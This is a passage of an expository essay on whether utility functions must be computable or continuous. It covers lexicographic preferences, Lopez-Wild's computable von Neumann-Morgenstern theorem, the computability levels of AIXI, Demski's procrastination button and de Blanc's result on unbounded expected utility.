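If fuel and water come only in rational amounts, the same lexicographic order does have a real-valued utility function. There are then only countably many pairs, so step 4 of Debreu's proof no longer gives a contradiction. Fishburn proves that every complete and transitive preference over countably many options has a utility function, by assigning a number to each option in turn.

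We list all the options in some order and give the first one utility 0. If the next option is better than all the earlier ones, we give it a higher number than any used so far, and if it is worse than all of them, we give it a lower number. If it is as good as an earlier option, we give it the same number. Otherwise, we give it a fraction between the utilities of the closest earlier options above and below it in the ranking, and such a fraction always exists. Fishburn takes the first suitable fraction from a fixed list, but the midpoint works too.

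For example, suppose the list begins (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1/2, 0). The first pair gets 0, and the second is better, so we can give it 2. The pair (0, 1) lies between them and gets 1. The pair (0, 2) lies between (0, 1) and (1, 0) and gets 3/2. The pair (1/2, 0) lies between (0, 2) and (1, 0) and gets 7/4. We never have to change these numbers when we add later pairs, because there is always room for another fraction.

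If a program receives the amounts as fractions, it can compare any two pairs exactly, so it can carry out this procedure and compute a utility function for a lexicographic preference. The function is discontinuous. The pairs (1/2, 0), (1/3, 0), (1/4, 0), ... converge to (0, 0), but each of them is better than (0, 1), which is better than (0, 0). Their utilities therefore stay above that of (0, 1) and can't converge to that of (0, 0). This doesn't contradict the theorem that computable functions are continuous, because the program receives exact codes. If it received the same rational amounts as names, it could not compute any utility function for this preference.

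The procedure also gives a utility function for the driver's lotteries when the probabilities are fractions. This function ranks the lotteries correctly, but the utility of a lottery isn't the expected utility of its outcomes. Achmiz claims that someone who violates the continuity axiom has no utility function. The claim is therefore true if a utility function must be one whose expected value the agent maximises, but not if it only has to rank the options. If the probabilities can be any real numbers, Debreu's proof applies and there is no utility function of either kind.

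### Decidable preferences always have a utility function

More generally, a preference has a real-valued utility function if a program can always determine which of two options the agent prefers, or that the agent regards them as equally good. This holds whether the program reads finite codes or endless sequences. The counting proof about equality still works with "equally good" in place of "equal", and it shows that each level of the preference has a finite string that identifies it. There are therefore only countably many levels, and Fishburn's procedure gives each one a number.

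An ordinary program therefore can't always decide a preference that has no utility function. It can decide a preference like the driver's, where the choices between lotteries don't maximise any expected utility. A BSS machine can decide the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers because it compares real numbers exactly.

The table below compares these examples. Its last column shows whether a program can compute a suitable utility function or, if none exists, whether it can always determine which of two options is better. L is the uncomputable limit of the Specker sequence.

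| Preference | Coding of the inputs | Has a real-valued utility function | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with utility equal to the amount up to 1 litre and 1 above that | Names | Yes | Yes |
| Expected step utility | Fractions | Yes | Yes |
| Expected step utility | Names | Yes | No |
| Expected utility, with utility equal to the amount up to L litres and L above that | Fractions or names | Yes | No |
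| Lexicographic, lotteries over three outcomes | Probabilities as fractions | Yes for ranking lotteries, but not as an expected utility | Yes |
| Lexicographic, lotteries over three outcomes | Probabilities as names of any real numbers | No | No |
| Lexicographic, pairs of rational numbers | Fractions | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic, pairs of rational numbers | Names | Yes | No |
| Lexicographic, pairs of real numbers | Names | No | No |
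| Lexicographic, pairs of real numbers | Exact real numbers in a BSS machine | No | Only on a BSS machine |

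## Computable and constructive theorems on utility and choice

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that an agent satisfying its axioms has a utility function, but does not give a program for computing it. An agent might only compare options, without storing any utilities. So the second premise of Adele Lopez's argument, that an agent with a utility function computes it, is not obvious. The philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild supports a version of this premise in *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, which proves that, under certain assumptions, a program can work out an agent's utilities from its preferences. The paper appeared in *Synthese* in 2025, according to the philosophy directory PhilPeople.

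### Computing utilities from preferences

Lopez-Wild starts with simple lotteries, which have finitely many outcomes from a fixed list and probabilities that are fractions. For fuel, the list could contain every fractional number of litres. A name for any other lottery is a sequence of simple lotteries that approach it. Two lotteries are close if small shifts in the outcomes and probabilities turn one into the other. For example, a sure litre is within 0.01 of a lottery that gives 1.005 litres with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise.

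A preference is computable continuous if it meets two conditions:

1. It is continuous, so small enough changes to two lotteries never overturn a strict preference between them.
2. For each simple lottery, a program can list regions that together contain exactly the lotteries strictly better than it, and can do the same for the lotteries strictly worse. Given the name of a lottery, the program can therefore confirm that it is better or worse than the simple one.

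The theorem is that if such a preference also satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the agent maximises the expected value of some computable utility function.

Like the classical proof, this one compares lotteries with mixtures of two others, here simple lotteries R and S with utilities 0 and 1. If a lottery ranks between R and S, its utility is the weight on S in the mixture that is exactly as good. The classical proof does not show how to find that weight, and a program generally can't confirm that two lotteries are exactly equally good.

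A program can instead bound the weight from above and below. The mixture with weight 0.7 on S has utility 0.7, so if the program confirms that a simple lottery D is worse than this mixture, D's utility is below 0.7. If it also confirms that D is better than the mixture with weight 0.6, D's utility is between 0.6 and 0.7. The program runs the comparisons with all such mixtures in parallel until the bounds are as close as it needs. If D's utility is exactly 0.7, the comparison with the 0.7 mixture never ends, but the comparisons with the 0.69 and 0.71 mixtures do.

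If a lottery D is better than S, the program mixes D with R. If an equal mixture of D and R is still better than S, then D's utility is above 2. If D is worse than R, the program mixes D with S. If an equal mixture of D and S is still worse than R, then D's utility is below −1.

The last step extends this to lotteries that are not simple. Whenever an agent prefers Q to P, an equal mixture of the two lies between them in the agent's ranking, and by continuity so does any simple lottery close enough to the mixture. To confirm that P has utility below 0.7, the program therefore looks for a simple lottery that the agent prefers to P and that has utility below 0.7. The utility of an amount, such as 1 litre, is the utility of getting that amount for certain.

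If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, the search for R and S never ends, but then any constant is a suitable utility function.

The theorem doesn't imply that every utility function of such an agent is computable. Adding L, the uncomputable limit of the Specker sequence, to every value of a computable utility function gives a new function that represents the same preferences but that no program can compute. Lopez's second premise is therefore plausible only if it means that at least one of the agent's utility functions is computable.

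### Continuity as an assumption

Using this theorem as evidence that computable agents have continuous preferences would be circular, because continuity is the first condition in the definition. The theorem doesn't apply, for example, to the agent that maximises its expected step utility. A program can decide every choice this agent faces between simple lotteries, since it can compare fractional amounts with 1 exactly. But the agent's choices between sure amounts and a coin toss for 2 litres or nothing showed that its preference isn't continuous.

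The second condition excludes this agent too, because no program that reads names can confirm that a sure litre is better than the coin toss. Both conditions are reasonable for an agent that reads lotteries as names and can confirm all its strict preferences, but not for every agent that runs on a computer.

Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a utility function is computable and its outcomes form a computably compact space, the preference for higher expected utility is computably continuous and satisfies the axioms. A space is computably compact if a program can take any endless list of regions that together cover the space and find a stage by which the regions listed so far cover it. The amounts from 0 to 2 litres form such a space, but the amounts from 0 upwards without limit do not, because the ranges below 1 litre, below 2 litres, below 3 litres and so on together cover them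 all, but no finite number of these does.

The proof uses compactness to find an upper limit on the size of the utilities. Without this limit, a program could not compute expected utilities from names, because a finite part of a lottery's name never rules out a tiny chance of some distant outcome with an enormous utility. If the limit is 10, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance can contribute at most 0.00001 to the expected utility.

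Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without computable compactness. It can't hold for every computable utility function. If utility equals the number of litres of fuel, with no upper limit, the preference is not continuous, as in the earlier example of lotteries with ever larger and less likely prizes. But the proof seems to need only a bound on the utilities, which can be any whole number larger than all of them. If so, the converse also holds for bounded utility functions on spaces that are not compact, such as the utility a/(1 + a) for a litres of fuel.

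The theorem covers only lotteries with known chances. Other classical theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices, and Lopez-Wild suggests looking for computable versions of them. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* treats the probabilities separately, starting from an agent's judgements about which events are more likely.

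### Preferences that nobody can verify

A program that can confirm every strict preference may be unable to confirm indifference, even if it receives the options as exact codes. Suppose each Turing machine has its own prize, whose utility is the number from the proof about equality. That number is 0 if the machine never halts and positive if it does. A blank ticket also has utility 0. These preferences satisfy Lopez-Wild's conditions, but a program that could always decide whether the agent is indifferent between a prize and the blank ticket would solve the halting problem.

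Prasad (2023) builds this kind of limit into the logic by counting a statement as true only where someone can verify it. Prasad proves an expected utility theorem without the law of excluded middle, the rule in ordinary logic that every statement is either true or false. The theorem concerns variable lotteries, which can differ from one point of a space to another. For instance, the points could be temperatures if a lottery's chances depend on the weather.

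Suppose a driver can use one of two fuel pumps. The first works with probability 1/2 at any temperature. The second works with probability 1/2 + t/100, where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius, between −50 and 50. The driver can measure t to any desired precision, but never exactly. If t is above 0, the driver can verify that the second pump is better, and if t is below 0, that the first is. If t is exactly 0, the pumps are equally likely to work, but every reading is also consistent with temperatures at which one pump is better, so the driver can verify neither a preference nor indifference. If a third pump also works with probability 1/2 at any temperature, the driver can verify indifference between it and the first, because they are equally likely to work at every temperature. Being unable to compare two options is therefore different from being indifferent between them.

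The classical theorem assumes that, of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. If "true" means "verifiable", this assumption fails for the first two pumps at 0 degrees. Prasad gives a counterexample to the classical theorem in this setting and proves a constructive replacement that represents preferences with continuous functions over the space instead of single numbers. The difference in expected utility between the first two pumps is a continuous function of temperature that passes through 0 at the freezing point. Between the first and third pumps, the difference is 0 at every temperature.

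Prasad also gives conditions under which utilities for separate regions of the space combine into a single representation. Combining them takes care because their zero points and units can differ. The calibration method fixes the scale with a lottery S that is better than a lottery R, but S might be better than R at some temperatures and not at others. Prasad's theorem adds an assumption called minimal comparability, which is sufficient for the result but not necessary.

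A version of the classical theorem holds again if the space's structure makes the logic classical. This happens when, for every region where someone can verify that a point is inside, they can also verify when a point is outside. If the temperature could only be a whole number of degrees and the thermometer reported it, the driver could verify that it was exactly 0 and that the two pumps were equally good.

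These theorems had precursors in economics. Douglas Bridges approached utility through constructive mathematics in *Preference and utility. A constructive development* (1982). Richter and Wong approached it through computability theory in *Computable preference and utility* (2000). They cite a "recursive counterexample" to Debreu's theorem on the existence of utility functions. "Recursive" is an older word for "computable", so the classical theorem apparently does not hold unchanged when everything in it has to be computable.

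### Choosing the better of two options

Continuous utility doesn't guarantee that an agent can always choose the best option. Suppose utility equals the amount of fuel, and the agent must choose between two tanks after reading names of the amounts in them. The choice is correct if the chosen tank holds at least as much as the other, so either choice is correct when the amounts are equal. The task therefore looks easier than testing for equality.

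No program can always choose a tank that holds at least as much as the other. If the program is given the name 0, 0, 0, and so on for both tanks, it must eventually choose one, after reading at most the first k members of each name. Suppose it chooses the first tank. The amount in the second could instead be 2^-k, which also has a name that begins with k zeros. The program would read the same members and again choose the first tank, which now holds less. If it chooses the second tank, the same change to the first produces the same mistake.

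Complete codes for the two amounts don't help either. Suppose a program, the Chooser, can take the codes of any two numbers and always pick one that is at least as large as the other. A programmer can use it to write another program, the Spoiler, which takes the text of any program and writes codes for two numbers that depend on what that program would do if given its own text. The first number is 2^-t if the program would stop at step t with the output "first", and 0 otherwise. The second is defined the same way for the output "second". The Spoiler then runs the Chooser on both codes, and outputs "second" if the Chooser picks the first number and "first" if it picks the second.

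Suppose we give the Spoiler its own text. If the Chooser picks the first number, the Spoiler outputs "second", which makes the second number positive and the first number 0, so the Chooser has picked the smaller one. If the Chooser picks the second number, the Spoiler outputs "first", and the Chooser is wrong again.

As with the tolerant tests described earlier, an agent can avoid the problem by accepting a small loss. If it chooses the tank whose name has the larger eighth member, that tank holds at most 2/256 of a litre (about 0.008 litres) less than the other. The same method works for any finite number of options. An agent that faces an endless series of choices can allow a loss of 0.005 on the first, 0.0025 on the second and so on, which keeps its total loss to at most 0.01.

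Continuity affects how good a choice an agent can guarantee. Suppose an agent with the step utility must choose between a fair coin toss for 2 litres of fuel or nothing and an amount of fuel whose name begins 1, 1, 1, and so on. If it takes the fuel, the amount might be just below 1 litre, and if it takes the coin toss, the amount might be exactly 1 litre. Either way it could lose 1/2 in expected utility, and no program can guarantee a smaller loss. Even with a computable utility function, an agent that reads names can't guarantee an exactly best choice, but it can guarantee one as close to the best as it likes.

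### How hard it is to compute AIXI

The same gap between exact and near-best choice appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives a positive weight to every environment in a class that includes all the computable ones, and chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward, with distant rewards counting for less. This discounted total is a continuous function of the history, because events far enough in the future barely affect it, so AIXI's difficulties do not come from jumps in its utility.

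Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, used the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. In the simplified form used here, level 1 contains what an ordinary program can compute. Level 2 contains what a program can compute with an oracle for the halting problem, or equivalently, what is limit-computable. Level 3 requires an oracle that can also decide whether level 2 programs halt, and each further level adds a stronger oracle of the same kind. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at level 2 or below, since ordinary programs cannot even approximate anything higher.

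The easiest case is an agent that already knows its environment, if the environment and the discounting are computable. To choose actions within a fixed margin of the best, the agent needs to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, everything after the next seven steps makes up less than 1% of the total value. A program can work through the finitely many possible futures up to that point and compute each action's value closely enough, so near-best choice is at level 1.

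An exactly best choice is at level 2. As with the step utility, a program can make a guess and revise it at most once. Here it starts with the first of two actions and switches to the second if it confirms that the second is better. If the two are equally good, the program can never confirm this, so it keeps checking forever. Leike and Hutter show more generally that if the values of actions are at some level, near-best choice is at the same level, and exactly best choice is at most one level higher because of possible ties.

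| Agent | Exactly best choice | Choice within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a known, computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with an endless future, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI with an endless future, revised definition | Level 3 | Level 2 |

These levels are upper limits, and the true level may be lower for some versions of AIXI. But exact AIXI is never at level 1. Suppose a program computed its choices. Then some computable environment would run the same program, give no reward while the agent followed the program, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviated. AIXI would give this environment some positive weight w. As it kept receiving no reward, AIXI would learn to predict this, and the value it expected from its own policy would fall below w. But deviating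 would be worth at least w, so its policy would not be the best.

Near-best AIXI can be uncomputable too, even without ties. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives 1 at every later step if a certain machine halts, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. AIXI's weights depend on a choice of universal programming language, and some languages give this environment a large weight. With such a language, the values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8. Any agent that always comes within 1/9 of the best value must choose the second action exactly when the machine halts, so it would solve the halting problem. A larger margin would avoid this example, but the agent in a known environment can make its margin as small as it likes.

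The possibility that an environment ends also explains why the table has two definitions. The original one counts only futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing, forever. Under the original definition, AIXI takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so AIXI takes the 1. The revised definition also makes near-best choice easier to compute. Since rewards are never negative, including later steps never lowers the total, so a program can approximate it from below. This moves near-best choice from level 3 to level 2, which means a program can make guesses that converge to such a choice.

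### Later work on AIXI

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another limit-computable agent, based on BayesExp, an agent that sets aside periods for exploration. The new agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment in the class, the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 over time. Near-best AIXI, by contrast, is close to the best only when measured using AIXI's own weights.

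AIXI's uncomputability also limits the environments it can consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which excludes any environment containing another AIXI. AIXI therefore gives no weight to meeting an agent like itself, and the paper argues for a wider class of environments.

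*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, a program can approximate these values from below, with estimates that never decrease. This is stronger than limit-computability, but it doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's result, because near-best choice at level 2 needs only limit-computable values.

The paper also notes that a function that a program can approximate from below need only be lower semicontinuous. Its value can jump up, but not down, as the input moves away from a point. One example is the discontinuous function that is 1 if an endless sequence of coin tosses contains heads and 0 otherwise. A program can start at 0 and raise its guess to 1 if it reads heads.

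## Thought experiments about unending futures

An agent with the step utility can compute it if its fuel pump reports whole millilitres, because a program can read the whole report. But if an agent cares about an unending future, its utility depends on a history, an endless sequence with one event for each time step. No program can read all of a history, even when each event is just a yes or no. The continuity argument therefore applies to such an agent even if none of its inputs is a real number.

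### Continuity for histories

Two histories are close if they agree on a long beginning. A utility function is continuous at a history if, for any margin of error, some finite beginning of that history determines the utility to within that margin, whatever happens afterwards.

The proof that computable functions of real numbers are continuous also works for computable utility functions on histories. A program that computes a utility to within 0.01 reads only finitely many events, say k, before it outputs an answer, so all histories that begin with those k events have utilities within 0.02 of each other. The proof does not need extra-accurate names here, because the program reads the events themselves.

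If only finitely many different events can happen at each step, then for any given accuracy there is also a single limit, across all histories, on how many events the program reads. Suppose there were no such limit. Then the program would still be reading after arbitrarily long beginnings of histories. Infinitely many of these beginnings would share a first event, infinitely many of those would share a second, and so on. The shared events would form a history on which the program never answered, which is impossible because it answers on every history.

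The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy stated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research plan for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, that computable utility functions are automatically continuous. A commenter, Frank_R, proposed a counterexample: a function that follows one rule for sequences that never contain the symbol 2 and another for those that do. The function is discontinuous because a 2 can still appear after any beginning without one. Frank_R believed it was computable in the sense that, for each level of accuracy, some program could find the value to that accuracy from finitely many symbols.

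The reply was that a computable function needs one program that works for every accuracy, and that this function fails even the weaker test. On a sequence without a 2, a program must produce its output after reading finitely many symbols, so it gives the same output for a sequence that begins with those symbols but contains a 2 later. Frank_R withdrew the example and wrote a proof of Kosoy's claim, which also relies on the program stopping after reading finitely many symbols.

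### Discounted reward

Frank_R also proved that discounted reward is continuous. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The largest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. After n steps, the remaining rewards can add at most 10 × 0.9^n. This is less than 0.01 after 66 steps, so the first 66 rewards determine the total to within 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same precision takes 917 steps.

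The proof needs a limit on the size of the rewards. If the largest possible reward doubled at each step, it would grow faster than the discount factor could shrink it, and no number of steps would be enough.

Frank_R noted that if utility is continuous, only finitely many events can influence it by more than any given amount. That may not suit an agent that cares as much about the distant future as about the present. But without discounting, the total reward may not exist, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. Such an agent could instead care about its long-run average reward. This average is discontinuous at every history, because any finite beginning can be followed by rewards of 0 forever, which give an average of 0, or by rewards of 1 forever, which give an average of 1. Frank_R observed that learning theorists usually avoid these problems by assuming either discounting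 or a last time step.

Even with discounting, no program can always decide which of two histories has the higher total. Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested allowing only utility functions for which a program can decide this. Someone replied that such a function could depend on only finitely many time steps, which would exclude discounted reward. A program that compares a history with itself must output "equal" after reading only a finite beginning, so every other history with that beginning must have the same utility.

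### Demski's button

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski considers a goal that no discounted reward can express. An agent can press a button on any day. A history has utility 10 if the agent ever presses the button, and −10 if it never does. On any day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it gets −10. This is a version of the procrastination paradox.

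A history can be written as a sequence with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. If the first press comes on day 1,000, the history begins with 999 zeros. The history with no press begins the same way, but its utility is lower by 20. The same is true for any number of zeros, so the utility function is discontinuous at the all-zero history. As with the endless record of coin tosses that may never show heads, a program reading the history can confirm a press but can never confirm that no press will come. Even the agent's own code is not always enough to settle this, because whether a program will ever press a button is the same kind of question as whether it will ever halt.

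One commenter objected that Demski had chosen an awkward description. If the agent cares only about whether anyone ever presses the button, only two worlds matter, "pressed" and "not pressed", and a program can easily assign a utility to each. Demski replied that the agent observes only whether someone presses the button on a particular day, and that two worlds are too few to represent those observations. Like Leong's label for real numbers, the two-world description assumes that someone has already settled the question.

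Demski also described a richer version in which each day brings its own reward, and these rewards together never outweigh the button. In that version, reducing the history to two worlds would lose information the agent cares about.

Someone who requires utility functions to be computable can welcome the result, since the requirement excludes this puzzle. Demski thinks the puzzle is instead a reason to drop the requirement, if the preference is legitimate. The goal is easy to understand, because a person who wants to keep a promise with no deadline has much the same preference.

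### When a best policy exists

A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action after every possible finite beginning of a history. For Demski's agent, pressing the button on the first day is a best policy. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter give a similar example with no best policy. The agent is rewarded only for its first press, and a first press at step t gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5, and pressing at step 10 gives 0.9. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but never pressing gives 0. Every policy is therefore worth less than 1, and pressing at a late enough step beats any given policy.

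Upper semicontinuity, a weaker condition than continuity, would guarantee a best policy. A utility function is upper semicontinuous if, for any given history and any margin above zero, no history close enough to the given one is better by more than that margin, though it can be much worse.

If only finitely many events are possible at each step, an upper semicontinuous utility function always has a best history. Take a sequence of histories whose utilities approach the upper limit of what is achievable. Infinitely many of these histories share a first event, infinitely many of those share a second, and so on. The shared events form a history h, and some histories in the sequence are as close to h as we like. If h fell short of the upper limit, histories very close to it would be better by more than a fixed margin, which upper semicontinuity rules out. So h is a best history. In Wyeth and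 Hutter's example, h is the history in which the agent never presses the button. Its utility is 0 although nearby histories have utilities close to 1, so the function is not upper semicontinuous there.

The same method finds a best policy when the environment involves chance. We list all possible finite beginnings and choose the policy's action after each one in turn, instead of choosing the events of a single history. If two policies agree on all beginnings of up to n steps, everything that happens in those steps has the same probability under both, so expected utility is upper semicontinuous if the utility function is.

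This method relies on the compactness of the set of histories, which depends on each step having finitely many possibilities. Suppose an agent can name any whole number n, starting from 1, and receives utility 1 − 1/n. This utility is continuous because it depends only on the first event, but there is no best number.

The table below compares several versions of the button.

| Utility of a first press at step t | Utility of never pressing | Continuous | Upper semicontinuous | Best policy |
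|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | No | No | Press at any step |
| 1 − 1/t | 0 | No | No | None |
| 1 − 1/t | 1 | Yes | Yes | Never press |
| −10 | 10 | No | Yes | Never press |
| 0.9^t | 0 | Yes | Yes | Press at step 1 |

Upper semicontinuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but Demski's button in the first row shows that one can exist without it. The agent in the fourth row must never press the button. No program can compute this agent's utility from its history, because the agent might always press the button later, but a program that never presses it follows the best policy. This is a problem for the second premise of Lopez's argument, that an agent with a utility function computes it.

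### AIXI with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter use compactness to generalise AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises its discounted reward. They replace reward with a non-negative utility function on histories, which must be continuous but need not be computable, and show that a best policy still exists. Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes their paper as an early conference version without complete proofs.

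Some of the environments that AIXI considers may stop producing observations, so the utility function must also cover histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two interpretations of such an ending. It could mean that the agent dies, in which case the finished history needs its own utility. It could also mean only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, in which case they suggest giving the finished history the utility of its worst possible continuation.

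The choice of rule can reverse the agent's preferences. In one of their examples, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to its choice. Action 2 also has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the history ends, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Under the worst-case rule, each missing reward counts as 1, the smallest reward, and always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3.

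The worst-case rule extends the earlier result about approximating AIXI's values from below to any continuous, nonnegative utility function that a program can approximate from below. With the other interpretation, this can fail if some rewards are negative. But the worst-case rule also makes the end of the world as bad as the worst future that could have followed, and many people would prefer an early end to that future.

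### Values for events instead of worlds

Demski argues against "reductive utility", the view that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical worlds, its preferences give each world a number, and a program can compute that number from a full description of the world. Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which assigns probabilities and values directly to events. Events are propositions the agent can consider, such as "I press the button this week". The framework doesn't need complete worlds, because it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail.

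The value of an event corresponds to the agent's expected utility if that event happens. If A and B cannot both happen, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose Demski's agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to first pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3, and so on. Pressing on any day has value 10, and never pressing has value −10. At the start, the agent is equally likely to press and never to press, so the value of its future is 0.

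If day 1 passes without a press, the remaining possibilities are a later press, which originally had probability 1/4, and no press at all, which had probability 1/2. The rule then gives a value of (1/4 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10)) / (3/4), or about −3.3. After a second day without a press the value is −6, and after ten days it is about −9.98. Pressing the button immediately always has value 10, so the agent presses it on day 1.

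The agent can do all of these calculations with fractions and never has to determine whether a complete history contains a press. Demski concludes that an agent needs computable expectations but not a computable function on worlds. The framework still covers any ordinary combination of probabilities and a utility function. If Demski is right, a computable agent can have coherent preferences whose utility function on histories is discontinuous.

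Demski acknowledges that this example doesn't solve the logical puzzle of an agent reasoning about its own future behaviour, and that the expectations may be very hard to calculate if the agent's beliefs are complicated. The essay therefore favours an approach based on logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. An agent using this approach would press the simple button, since any doubt about pressing it later makes pressing now better. But if waiting brought some benefit, the agent might wait forever, always expecting to stop. Logical induction doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about questions that no program can decide. Demski says that people who built such a system might reasonably object to this behaviour, so it could count as an alignment problem.

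### Kosoy's objections and Demski's answers

In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers do not yet thoroughly understand rational agents with computable ones, and Kosoy thinks it is usually better to understand a simple case before generalising. In the comments, Kosoy added that discontinuous utility functions seem strange and poorly motivated, and that an agent with one may have no best policy.

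Kosoy also questioned how often an agent could compute all the expectations it needs when it can't compute the utility function. Suppose fair coin tosses choose a program at the start, and a device presses the button on day n if that program halts after n steps. An agent can compute the probability of any sequence of events over the first n days by running all programs of up to n digits for n steps. But the probability that the device ever presses the button is Chaitin's halting probability, which no program can compute. If that probability is p, the value of the future at the start is 20p − 10, so no program can compute that either.

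The example shows that an agent can make computable predictions for every finite period and still have uncomputable expectations. Demski's calculation worked because the agent began with a known probability of never pressing the button.

Demski does not think agents must obey countable additivity, the rule for adding up the probabilities of an endless list of possibilities. An agent can check only finitely many of its beliefs, so it cannot enforce the rule. Without it, an agent in Kosoy's example could use the correct probabilities for every finite period but give probability 1 to the device pressing the button eventually. Its expectations would then be easy to compute, but after a million days without a press, it would still be certain that a press was coming. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, by contrast, defends the rule for bounded agents.

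Demski allows discontinuous utility functions so that the theory covers as many coherent preferences as possible and does not exclude preferences that people actually have. If a person watching a machine put off pressing the button would insist that it press the button now, the machine is not doing what that person wants. Demski would have the machine learn from such reactions, because there is no foolproof test for whether it will procrastinate forever.

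In reply to the point about best policies, Demski suggested aiming for a bounded loss. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, no policy is best, but pressing at step 100 comes within 0.01 of the upper limit, and pressing at step 1,000 comes within 0.001. A designer could choose an acceptable loss and find a policy that stays within it. Demski expected this to be harder for utilities than for beliefs, and had not yet done anything to confirm the intuition that allowing discontinuous preferences would help.

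### Unbounded utilities

This approach doesn't work if the first press at step t has utility t. Utility then has no upper limit, so for any pressing time, a later one is better by as much as we like. An agent can choose its pressing time at random so that its expected utility is infinite. For example, it could toss a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and press the button on the first heads. It gets utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although the agent stops after a finite time with probability 1.

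Peter de Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that a similar problem affects every policy of an agent like AIXI if its utility function is unbounded. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities from the environment's code.
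- For any number, a program can find a finite sequence of observations that guarantees a utility above that number.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility function is unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot choose between policies by comparing their expected utilities.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can print enormous numbers. For each program that prints a number, there is an environment that runs the program and then produces observations with at least that much utility. The environment's code is only slightly longer than the program, so its probability is not extremely small. The largest number that a program up to a given length can print exceeds every computable function of that length infinitely often, so it also exceeds the inverse of the lower bound on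 the environment's probability infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge.

The second assumption is important. If the probabilities of complicated environments shrank faster than any computable function, the sum might converge.

This problem is different from a discontinuity. Suppose the first observation is a whole number, and utility equals that number. The utility function is continuous and computable but unbounded, so under de Blanc's assumptions every policy has infinite expected utility. Demski's button has a discontinuous utility function, but expected utility always lies between −10 and 10.

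If only finitely many events are possible at each step, an unbounded utility function must be discontinuous. Given histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on, the method of shared events produces a history with arbitrarily high utilities arbitrarily close to it. Demski can therefore say that requiring computability also excludes the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected value. For example, if the gamble is recorded as an endless series of coin tosses, and the prize is 2^n when the first tails comes on toss n, the utility function is discontinuous at the record with no tails. But if a single observation can report a prize of any size, the utility function can be continuous and the paradox can still arise.

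De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the theorem. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges. An agent could also consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own observations, as people care about their families and not just about seeing them. De Blanc's last option is an uncomputable utility function. If the utility of a sequence of observations is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded, but every policy has finite expected utility.

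## Observations of real machines and experiments with learning programs

A one-line program can take a number x and return 1 if x equals 0 and 0 otherwise. It runs almost instantly on any laptop, but the function it appears to compute jumps at 0, which seems to contradict the theorem that computable functions of real numbers are continuous. The step utility is just as easy to program, with a test for whether the amount is at least 1.

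### Floating-point numbers

Most programs store real numbers in floating-point form, as a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of 2. The common double-precision format uses 64 bits, so it can represent at most 2^64 different numbers. Escardó calls floating-point numbers "machine numbers" and stresses that there are only finitely many.

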